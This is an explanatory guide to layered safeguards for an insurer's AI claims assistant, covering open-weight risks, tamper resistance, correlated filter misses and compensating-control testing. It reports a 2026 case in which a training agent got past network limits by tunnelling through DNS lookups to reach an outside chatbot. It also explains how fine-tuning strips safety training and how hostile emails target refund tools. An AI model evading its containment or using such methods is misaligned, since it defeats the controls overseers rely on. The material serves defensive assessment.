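OpenAI concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and recommends several independent controls for each security objective. It also calls for compensating controls against attacks on the control system itself. In another account of its safeguards, OpenAI reports that meeting the higher standards has been very costly and has delayed its research.

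OpenAI adds that its current monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew the details of this incident when it improved the monitoring, so the claim doesn't show how well the monitoring would catch a different kind of escape.

### The September 2026 incident

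In a different escape on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the controls that were supposed to limit it to an offline copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

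The web proxy blocked the agent's direct request to an outside chatbot. But the environment's Domain Name System (DNS) resolver, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, could reach the public internet. The agent used a gap in the filtering of DNS lookups to exchange questions and answers with the chatbot. As in July, a supporting service had more access than the component it served.

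The assumption about monitoring held up better. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an alert came within 15 minutes. But the run should have stopped automatically and didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. According to Business Standard, they stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI has since added blocking at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented this access, and restricted DNS lookups to a short list. It abandoned training that model and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. In August, the company had already promised two layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, so that design had evidently not yet covered DNS in this environment.

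The insurer's old model is much weaker than these agents and is unlikely to discover unknown flaws in a server, but an attacker who controls it through an email may have help from a stronger model. So the insurer should list every service that the sandbox can reach, including the gateway, the DNS resolver and the log store, and find out what each of those can reach. It should also try to connect to an outside address and look up an outside name from inside the sandbox. If either succeeds, the boundary has a gap. If both fail but no alarm arrives, or the automatic shutdown doesn't work, the insurer has the same fault that kept OpenAI's agent running for hours.

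## Open-weight models and copies outside the operator's control

Even if the insurer completely isolates its own model server, it cannot control copies of the model elsewhere. The developer published the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on a rented machine without a gateway, a filter or a permission check.

### A protected deployment and a protected model

A wrapper can support the claim that the insurer's own deployment of a model is protected, but not that every copy is, because the insurer only decides what reaches its own server. Some people with other copies will not want to install the wrapper. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call outside safeguards trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

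The insurer's four requirements all concern its own deployment. A stranger's copy of the model can't open the insurer's files or call its refund tool, so R1 to R4 don't depend on what the stranger does with that copy. But a requirement like "this model must not help anyone build a weapon" concerns the model itself, and the insurer's gateway can help meet it only for the insurer's own users.

Stolen weights create the same problem for a closed model. Anthropic's filters, for example, run on machines that Anthropic controls, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters. The other layers around a closed model therefore depend on the developer keeping the weights secret. If the insurer fine-tuned its model on past claims and a thief stole the weights, R3 (keeping one customer's data from anyone else) could fail even if the gateway worked perfectly.

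A developer also can't take a published model back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it.

Public weights can also help someone attack the insurer's deployment. Bans and rate limits restrict how often an attacker can try a hostile email on the insurer, but an attacker with a copy of the model can test thousands of emails at home and send only the most promising one. That email may still fail, because the insurer's prompt and filter will differ from the attacker's test setup, but the insurer shouldn't count on the attacker needing many attempts. The £200 limit on refunds is unaffected, because practice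 doesn't change what the payment system accepts.

### How long safety training lasts

Copies of a model's weights don't include the wrapper, so the developer of an open-weight model has to put any lasting safeguard into the weights. The usual safeguard is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, so researchers measure how many steps of further training a safeguard survives, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples.

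Ordinary safety training does badly on this measure. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have consistently undone it within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and people have produced thousands of modified text models specifically to remove safeguards.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means a compliant, specific and convincing answer. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a compliant model that has lost its knowledge is of little use to an attacker. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

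Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than deliberate attacks did. If the insurer fine-tunes its model on old claims, it should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards.

Tamper-resistant training tries to prevent this, for example by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during training and penalising the model when the attack works. Developers of these methods often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that in tests by other researchers, the best methods withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps. One reason may be that developers train against a narrow range of attacks and other researchers then try different ones.

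Five of the models in *TamperBench* had such defences. The most successful, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version. Booster, after Hossain and colleagues tuned it, cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. Under the full-strength attack, the scores were 0.82 or higher again. These defences may be worth having against accidents and half-hearted attempts, but they don't justify calling a published model protected.

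### Leaving the knowledge out

Safety training teaches a model not to use something it knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing text on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data, which was the case for about 92% of them.
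2. A small classifier judged the remaining documents and removed those it considered dangerous.

A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. This discarded much harmless text about biology, but O'Brien and colleagues measured no loss of unrelated abilities. The two-stage filter needed less than 1% as much computing as training.

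The researchers tested the models' knowledge with an existing set of multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology, which they first repaired because always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They then attacked their own models with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the rival method, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous text.

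The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The research dataset and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to create, even though the material was only a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

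Filtering also has gaps that more filtering would not close. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a paper's abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding the scrambling method prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a prompt containing the answer.

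Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies, such as producing abuse or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can show a tendency without any precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering would probably do little for R4, the rule that no outside text may cause a refund, because following a stranger's instruction is a tendency and requires no special knowledge.

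### Results from 2026

Later work partly supports filtering. *DETER* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which removing individual tokens instead of whole documents preserved more useful knowledge and worked better as models grew. But Casper and colleagues mention a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and suggest that the filter's details matter.

In October, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) described an experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models. Researchers rescaled some of the unfiltered model's weights without changing its answers. It then relearned the subject more slowly than the filtered model, although it had lost no knowledge, so slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge is missing. When the researchers also rescaled the filtered model, the gap widened, and the filtered model reached the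 experiment's training target in a median of 125 updates. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10,000 steps, which came from a different test, but it shows that a step count means little without a description of the attack.

Other researchers are looking for less expensive ways to get the benefits of data filtering, or for ways to improve on it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train dual-use skills into separate modules that a developer can remove. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the training data. The removal also withstood further training better than unlearning applied to a finished model. A developer could publish the weights without the module and keep the complete model behind its own gateway for trusted customers.

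*DETER* uses the text that a filter would throw away to make its subject harder for the model to learn later. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) has a similar aim, and tries to block the routes through which further training would change the model. Earlier methods did poorly once outsiders attacked them, so nobody should rely on either of these until other researchers have tried to break it.

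None of these methods can help the insurer with its present model, because the developer has already trained it. The insurer could consider them when it chooses its next model, but they would mainly protect the public from misuse of the model rather than protect the insurer from its emails.

### Guard models as an option

Some developers also publish guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two more, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters and classify text according to a policy the deployer writes. ROOST and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this "bring-your-own-policy".

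These guards are wrappers, and the deployer decides whether to run one, what its policy forbids and what happens to flagged text. If a developer publishes a model and a guard together, the insurer's assessor still has to check that the insurer has switched the guard on. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that anyone with the weights can bypass such a guard, but they still recommend publishing guards to help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give deployers something to build on.

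Because the guard is separate from the abandoned model, the insurer can replace the guard when a better one appears without changing the model. But an attacker can download the same guard and practise on it, so the insurer should keep its policy text private and still assume that some malicious emails will get through.

### Who is responsible for what

Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, argue that each party needs safety procedures of its own because the developer's controls don't travel with the weights. The parties control different things:

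| Party | What it controls | What it can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, tests, documentation, and when and how to publish | Copies after release |
| Hosting platform | Who can download a model, and which modified versions it offers | Copies that people already have |
| Anyone who modifies the model | Further training and the tests after it | What later users do with the modified version |
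| Deployer | Gateway, filters, permissions and logs of its own system | Other people's copies |

Licences add little control. Apache 2.0, which covers OpenAI's guard models, allows anyone to use, modify and deploy them. The models also come with a usage policy, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). But Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model don't reliably carry over to modified copies that other people upload, so anyone who downloads a copy may never learn of them. Even when a restriction does carry over, it only gives the developer grounds to complain if someone breaks it.

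In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model is responsible for the model, and a firm that builds it into a product is responsible for the resulting system (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). The insurer is therefore responsible for its claims assistant but not for how the developer trained the model.

Fine-tuning seldom changes this. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider, with duties for the model, only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. If the original figure is unavailable, as may well be the case for an abandoned model, a fixed threshold applies. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) puts this threshold at one-third of $10^{23}$ operations, or one-third of $10^{25}$ for a model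 with systemic risk, the legal category for the most powerful models.

This threshold measures how much computing a modification took, which says little about how dangerous the result is. In the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, the further training used

$$\frac{305\ \text{million tokens}}{550\ \text{billion tokens}} \approx 0.06\%$$

of the original amount, about 600 times less than one-third. Those models are probably too small for the EU rules to cover, but for a model trained on more text the share would be smaller still. Somebody who strips the safeguards from a model will therefore normally stay far below the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, however. Tse and colleagues describe the underlying test as whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and an authority could try to apply that to a stripped model.

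Developers that publish models under a free licence are exempt from some of the AI Act's duties. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk or developers that charge for commercial use, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

Because a release is permanent, some developers now publish in stages. According to the framework that Z.AI helped write, the company first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also commits the company to safety testing, staged releases and support for defenders. When the company published its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, it held back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing. But Willison (2026) found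 in *Inkling* that the model's documentation was much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers. This matters to deployers because they rely on the developer's account of anything they can't test themselves.

These policies all apply before release. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to do harm.

### What open weights give the insurer

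Open weights often help the insurer meet its own four requirements. If its assistant ran on a closed model instead and the supplier stopped fixing that model, the insurer could still put filters and permission checks around the assistant, but it could not examine the model, retrain it or move it to an isolated network. It would have to keep sending customers' emails to the supplier until the supplier switched the model off.

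With the weights, the insurer can give an auditor full access to the model and test attacks on a spare copy without asking permission. Outsiders can do the same and publish what they find. The October experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models was possible because O'Brien and colleagues had released them. The insurer can also train the model against attacks it has suffered, or pay someone to, and can keep using a version it has tested for as long as it likes.

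A closed supplier that is still active has an advantage because it can repair the model for all its customers at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A repair to an open-weight model helps only the deployers who install it. The right to repair a model is also little use to a firm that lacks the staff or data to do it, as the insurer does this year. Isolation is more realistic because the insurer needs only a separate machine and a firewall.

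## Testing whether the layers give equivalent protection

The insurer now has a gateway, a filter, permission rules and an approval step around its claims assistant. Before it counts any of them as a compensating control, it has to show that the substitute protects about as well as the missing control would have. "Equivalent" is too vague to test, so the insurer can ask four questions about the original requirement and then ask them again about the substitute:

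1. Purpose: why does the requirement exist?
2. Attacker: whom does it have to withstand, and what can that person do?
3. Failure: which event must not happen?
4. Evidence: what record would a native control have left to show that it worked?

The comparison is easy for R1 (identify every caller) because logins are familiar. A built-in login would block anyone on the office network without an account and record a name for each session, so an investigator could trace a refund to a person. The gateway does the same as long as nobody can bypass it. To check this, the insurer can compare the firewall's record of connections to the model server with the gateway's log. Any connection from an address other than the gateway's is a failure.

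R4 (let no outside text cause a refund) has no native control to copy, so the insurer has to compare each substitute with the requirement itself:

| Question | R4 | Filter alone | Restricted refund tool plus approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Money leaves only when the insurer has decided to pay | Fewer hostile emails reach the model | An employee decides on every refund |
| Attacker | Anyone who can get text to the assistant, try repeatedly and practise on a copy of the model | Stops attackers whose wording it recognises | Wording makes no difference to the tool, but a convincing invoice may fool the employee |
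| Failure | A refund that would not have happened without the outside text | Possible after any miss | Possible only if an employee approves it |
| Evidence | A trusted source for every refund | A score for each email, which doesn't explain any refund | A named approval for each refund |

The filter serves a different purpose from R4, so a better score would not make the filter equivalent. A vendor might argue that several imperfect filters together come close enough.

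### Why miss rates don't multiply

Suppose a filter and a second layer behind it each miss 1% of attacks. If they fail independently, an attack gets past both with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. But an attack email that gets past the filter may well be hard for the second layer to catch too. If the second layer misses 30% of the attacks that the filter missed, the joint miss rate is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 0.3%, thirty times as high. At ten attacks a day, the filter alone would let through about 36 a year, two independent layers about one every three years, and two layers with overlapping failures about 11 a year.

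Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same attacks:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two layers' results, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the layers are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same attacks. In the example, a correlation of only 0.29 produces the thirtyfold increase. The insurer can't work out $\rho$ from a vendor's miss rate for its own product, because $\rho$ also depends on the other layer.

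*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often layers that check an agent's actions before they run miss the same actions, using 560 actions that the layers should have blocked. One layer was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The pattern list missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.2%. Adding the pattern list to a judge therefore helped more than adding a second judge, although the list was less accurate on its own. Judges from different companies shared about as many misses as judges from the same company.

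This doesn't prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang planned a formal test of independence, and the data didn't pass it. No attacker adapted to the layers, and the actions came from the same project as the patterns. The patterns also missed 52.9% of one part of the data, which covered cloud systems they don't target. Even if a layer with that miss rate fails independently, it lets through about half of what the other layer misses.

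Adding more judges also gains less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, which of two answers was better. The average correlation between their errors was $\bar\rho = 0.206$, which gives an effective number of independent judges of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

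Three leading models from different companies judged answers correctly 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Detecting attacks is a different task, so the figures may not apply to the insurer's emails.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. The insurer should therefore avoid a judge built on the same base as its claims model. A different type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions. The two kinds tended to make the same errors, and chaining them gained little.

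Some of the overlap probably comes from attacks that are hard for every layer. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, attack difficulty explained 71% of the association between most of the layers on one target model, but only 34% on another. The insurer is exposed to the joint miss rate whatever causes the overlap.

One control in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue calls for redundant and independent filtering mechanisms where information passes between security domains. It defines independence mainly as having separate code and processes. That protects against a bug in one vendor's software, but two filters with no code in common can still misjudge the same email. An operator who cites this control for a pair of language-model filters should also measure how often both miss the same attack.

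### Testing the assembled system

The insurer could run the same 1,000 hostile emails through both layers and count the emails that both miss. If the filter missed ten and the other layer missed three of those ten, the insurer would estimate that the other layer misses 30% of the emails that get past the filter. But with only ten such emails, a 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The insurer would do better to collect many more emails that get past the filter and test the other layer on those.

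Even a good estimate of the overlap can be wrong for the finished system, because layers can change one another's inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an older open-weight model and attacked the whole stack. One of the seven, a guard model, cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3% by itself. Without it, the other six let through 57% of attacks, more than the 47% predicted from their separate results. The researchers also attacked four pairs of layers, and no pair blocked more attacks than its stronger layer did alone.

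The stack also blocked more legitimate use than expected. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven layers tested alone. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own.

One layer can break another. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), researchers wrapped four defences for an agent's memory around one another. The wrapping cut one defence off from the stored data, so it failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the problem before the reported runs. If the defence had failed without crashing the program, they could have mistaken the failure for a valid result.

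A panel of judges can still help. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, required several language models with different roles to approve each change to a cloud system. Unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with one judge to 0.3% with the panel. They tested their own prototype on their own scenarios and left out the ambiguous ones, where judges are presumably most likely to fail together. The result makes layering worth testing, but the insurer can't assume the same gain.

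### What a test without failures shows

Suppose the insurer sends 300 hostile emails through the whole system and none causes a refund. If each attack had a chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials:

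| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Refunds a year that this still allows, at ten attacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 347 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 36 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 11,000 | 0.03% | 1 |

A filter with a perfect score on 300 emails could therefore still allow 36 wrongful refunds a year, as many as the filter that misses 1%. In one of Yang's collections, none of the 129 actions got past both the patterns and a judge, but by the same formula, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

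The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one email are closer to one trial than to 300. The insurer should vary the trick, the language, the position of the hidden text and the type of document, and should let some testers adapt after each failure, as a real attacker would.

The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. In experiments by Alotaibi and Ahmed, one filter blocked every prompt containing a string of odd characters but none of 100 fluent prompts. The guard model that let through 3% of one family of attacks let through 19% of another, though the second used about a thirtieth of the search effort.

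Testing fixed rules takes fewer attacks and more inspection. The restricted refund tool accepts only a claim number, so the wording of an email can't affect it. A reviewer can read the code and then try the cases that matter: a claim without approval, one the insurer has already paid, an amount that changes after approval, and a direct call to the payment system. These tests can still miss a route nobody thought of. But a rule that refuses an unapproved claim once will refuse it every time, unless somebody changes the program or its settings.

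### The worksheet for R4

The card industry's *Appendix C Compensating Controls Worksheet* has six headings. The PCI Security Standards Council expects the documentation to show how a control meets its objective and addresses the risk, without relying on unwritten context. A reader who has never used the claims assistant should be able to follow the entries.

Suppose the insurer has tested the restricted refund tool through every route it knows, but hasn't yet tested the employees who approve refunds. An honest worksheet would then look like this:

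| Heading | Filter alone | Restricted refund tool plus approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Constraints | Unproven. No available model reliably ignores instructions in emails, but the insurer could remove the refund tool | Unproven, for the same reason |
| 2. Definition of the control | Unmet. A classifier holds suspicious emails, but any attack it misses reaches a model that can pay | Met. The payment system takes the payee from the file and the amount from an employee, and refuses a refund without approval |
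| 3. Objective | Unmet. R4 allows no wrongful refunds, and the filter only makes them rarer | Met for the assistant acting alone. Unproven where a false invoice or summary misleads the employee |
| 4. Identified risk | Unmet. Nothing behind the filter deals with its misses | Unproven. Employees may approve in haste, and a forged sender may open the wrong claim |
| 5. Validation | Unproven. 300 clean tests would still allow a miss rate of 1% | Met for the tool. Unproven for the employees |
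| 6. Maintenance | Unproven. The filter depends on its supplier for updates | Met, if the insurer adopts the retests, owner and expiry date described below |

The filter by itself fails, because three of its entries are unmet and more testing wouldn't change them. The restricted tool with approval has no unmet entries, but the insurer can't yet claim it is equivalent.

The constraint may be the hardest entry to defend. Slides from the Council (PCI SSC) rule out poor planning and "business convenience to please customers" as reasons for a compensating control. Faster refunds would count as business convenience, and the insurer could meet R4 today by taking the refund tool away from the assistant. It needs a stronger reason, such as having too few staff to pay refunds by hand within a legal deadline. It also can't argue that language models are hard to understand, because according to PCI SSC's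 *AI Principles*, complexity does not remove the need to meet a requirement. Without a real constraint, the card industry's rules would not allow a compensating control here, however well it worked.

The insurer can check the entries about employees by planting false claims among the real ones. If employees refuse all 60 planted claims, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of false claims they approve is about 5%. They would have to do far better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

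The planted claims should come with misleading summaries, because a model fooled by a hostile email may write a summary that also fools the employee. The two failures are therefore correlated, and a test that pairs false invoices with accurate summaries would make the approval step look safer than it is.

The insurer also has to decide whether a referral to a human counts as a success. In Yang's study, one judge missed 1.4% of the bad actions if referrals counted as catches, and 9.8% if they didn't. Five of the study's conclusions changed with this choice. If the insurer's filter refers a hostile email to an employee who then approves the refund, the test should record a failure.

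### What to retest after a change

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. Yang requested a particular judge from a supplier, and a different version answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was a field in the record of each call. The insurer's own model can't change this way because the weights are on its own machine, but a filter rented from a supplier can, so the insurer should log which version answered each call.

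A newer version of a judge isn't always stricter. One judge's newer version missed 95 of the 560 bad actions, while its older version missed 21. The newer version also wrongly flagged far fewer of the 379 harmless actions, 4 compared with 76, so it was probably more lenient in general. The test conditions differed somewhat between the two runs, and conditions also affect the results. In another run recorded under the same older version, the judge wrongly flagged only 6 harmless actions.

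| Change | What to retest | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The whole system on the stored attacks, the accuracy of summaries, and any probe that uses the model's activations | The refund tool's rule, if nobody changed its code |
| Prompt | The stored attacks and a sample of ordinary claims | The refund tool's rule and the gateway's identity checks |
| Tool | Every way in which money or data can leave, plus the permission rules and approval step | The filter's results on emails, if their format is the same |
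| Filter or its threshold | Hostile and harmless emails through the whole system, including the misses it shares with other layers | The refund tool's rule |

Changing the tools is the most dangerous of these. For example, a new tool for editing bank details could let an attacker redirect a payment without breaking the refund rule. Changing the model can't alter the rule, which is a practical advantage of controls that don't depend on the model's judgement.

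The insurer should keep its hostile emails as a permanent test set and add every attack that succeeds. It should also withhold some of them from the filter's supplier. If the supplier trains the filter on all of them, the filter may score well only because it has learned those emails.

Improving one layer doesn't always improve the system. Yang added patterns for cloud systems to the rule layer, which reduced that layer's misses by 20%. But when the rule layer was combined with three judges, the system caught no additional attacks, because the judges already caught everything the new patterns did. A firm that measured only the rule layer would have paid for patterns that gave the system no extra protection.

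### Monitoring, an owner and an expiry date

For R4, the most useful daily check is to match every payment with an approval. An ordinary program can do this from the payment system's records, and it should find no unmatched payments. The insurer should also track how often employees refuse refund requests and how long they spend on each request. If refusals fall towards zero and decisions take four seconds, employees have probably stopped checking.

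Somebody has to act on these figures. The head of claims could be responsible for the control, with authority to switch off the refund tool without asking anyone. A committee might take a week to make the same decision, and refunds would continue in the meantime.

The PCI, NIST and FDA rules on compensating controls don't set an expiry date, so the insurer has to choose one. Twelve months would match the card industry's annual review. Renewal should require new tests, because a signature alone doesn't show that the controls still work. If the insurer hasn't run those tests by the expiry date, the payment system should stop accepting refund requests from the assistant. A missed renewal would then be only an inconvenience, whereas automatic renewal could lose the insurer money.

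The insurer should also decide in advance when to remove the refund tool, because managers who depend on it will find reasons to wait. It could do so if any of these happens:

- A refund goes out without an approval, even for a small sum.
- Employees approve more than one in twenty planted claims.
- The insurer changes a tool and can't finish the retests within an agreed time.
- Nobody maintains the gateway or the payment rule any longer.

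The old model server needs separate conditions for replacement. The insurer should replace it if someone finds a serious vulnerability that an ordinary request through the gateway could trigger, since the gateway would pass the attack on. The insurer should also replace it once the documented constraint no longer applies, for example when the claims software supports a maintained alternative.

### Comparing the cost with replacement

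The added delay depends mostly on how long a claim waits for a person to approve it. The panel built by He and Yu added a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds per decision, depending on the risk, which customers waiting for an email wouldn't notice. Human approval takes longer because a claim that arrives in the evening has to wait until somebody is at work.

Whether the refund tool is worth keeping depends on how much work it saves. Suppose the insurer pays 40 small refunds a day. Paying one by hand takes five minutes, and approving one that the assistant has prepared takes three, so the tool saves 80 minutes a day, or about 330 hours over 250 working days. If planting false claims, rerunning attacks and checking payments takes more than 330 hours a year, the insurer is better off removing the tool, and the assistant could still summarise claims.

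A new model wouldn't change this calculation much. It might write better summaries and resist more attacks, but the insurer would still need the restricted tool and the approvals, so their cost is not a reason to replace the model.

The server is different, because a replacement with logins and proper records would itself meet R1 and R2. Suppose that replacing it costs £30,000, and that the extra isolation, monitoring and audits for the old one cost £12,000 a year. Replacement would then pay for itself in two and a half years, even without counting the risk from vulnerabilities that nobody will patch. If the insurer expects to run the assistant for five years, keeping the old server would cost twice as much as replacing it.
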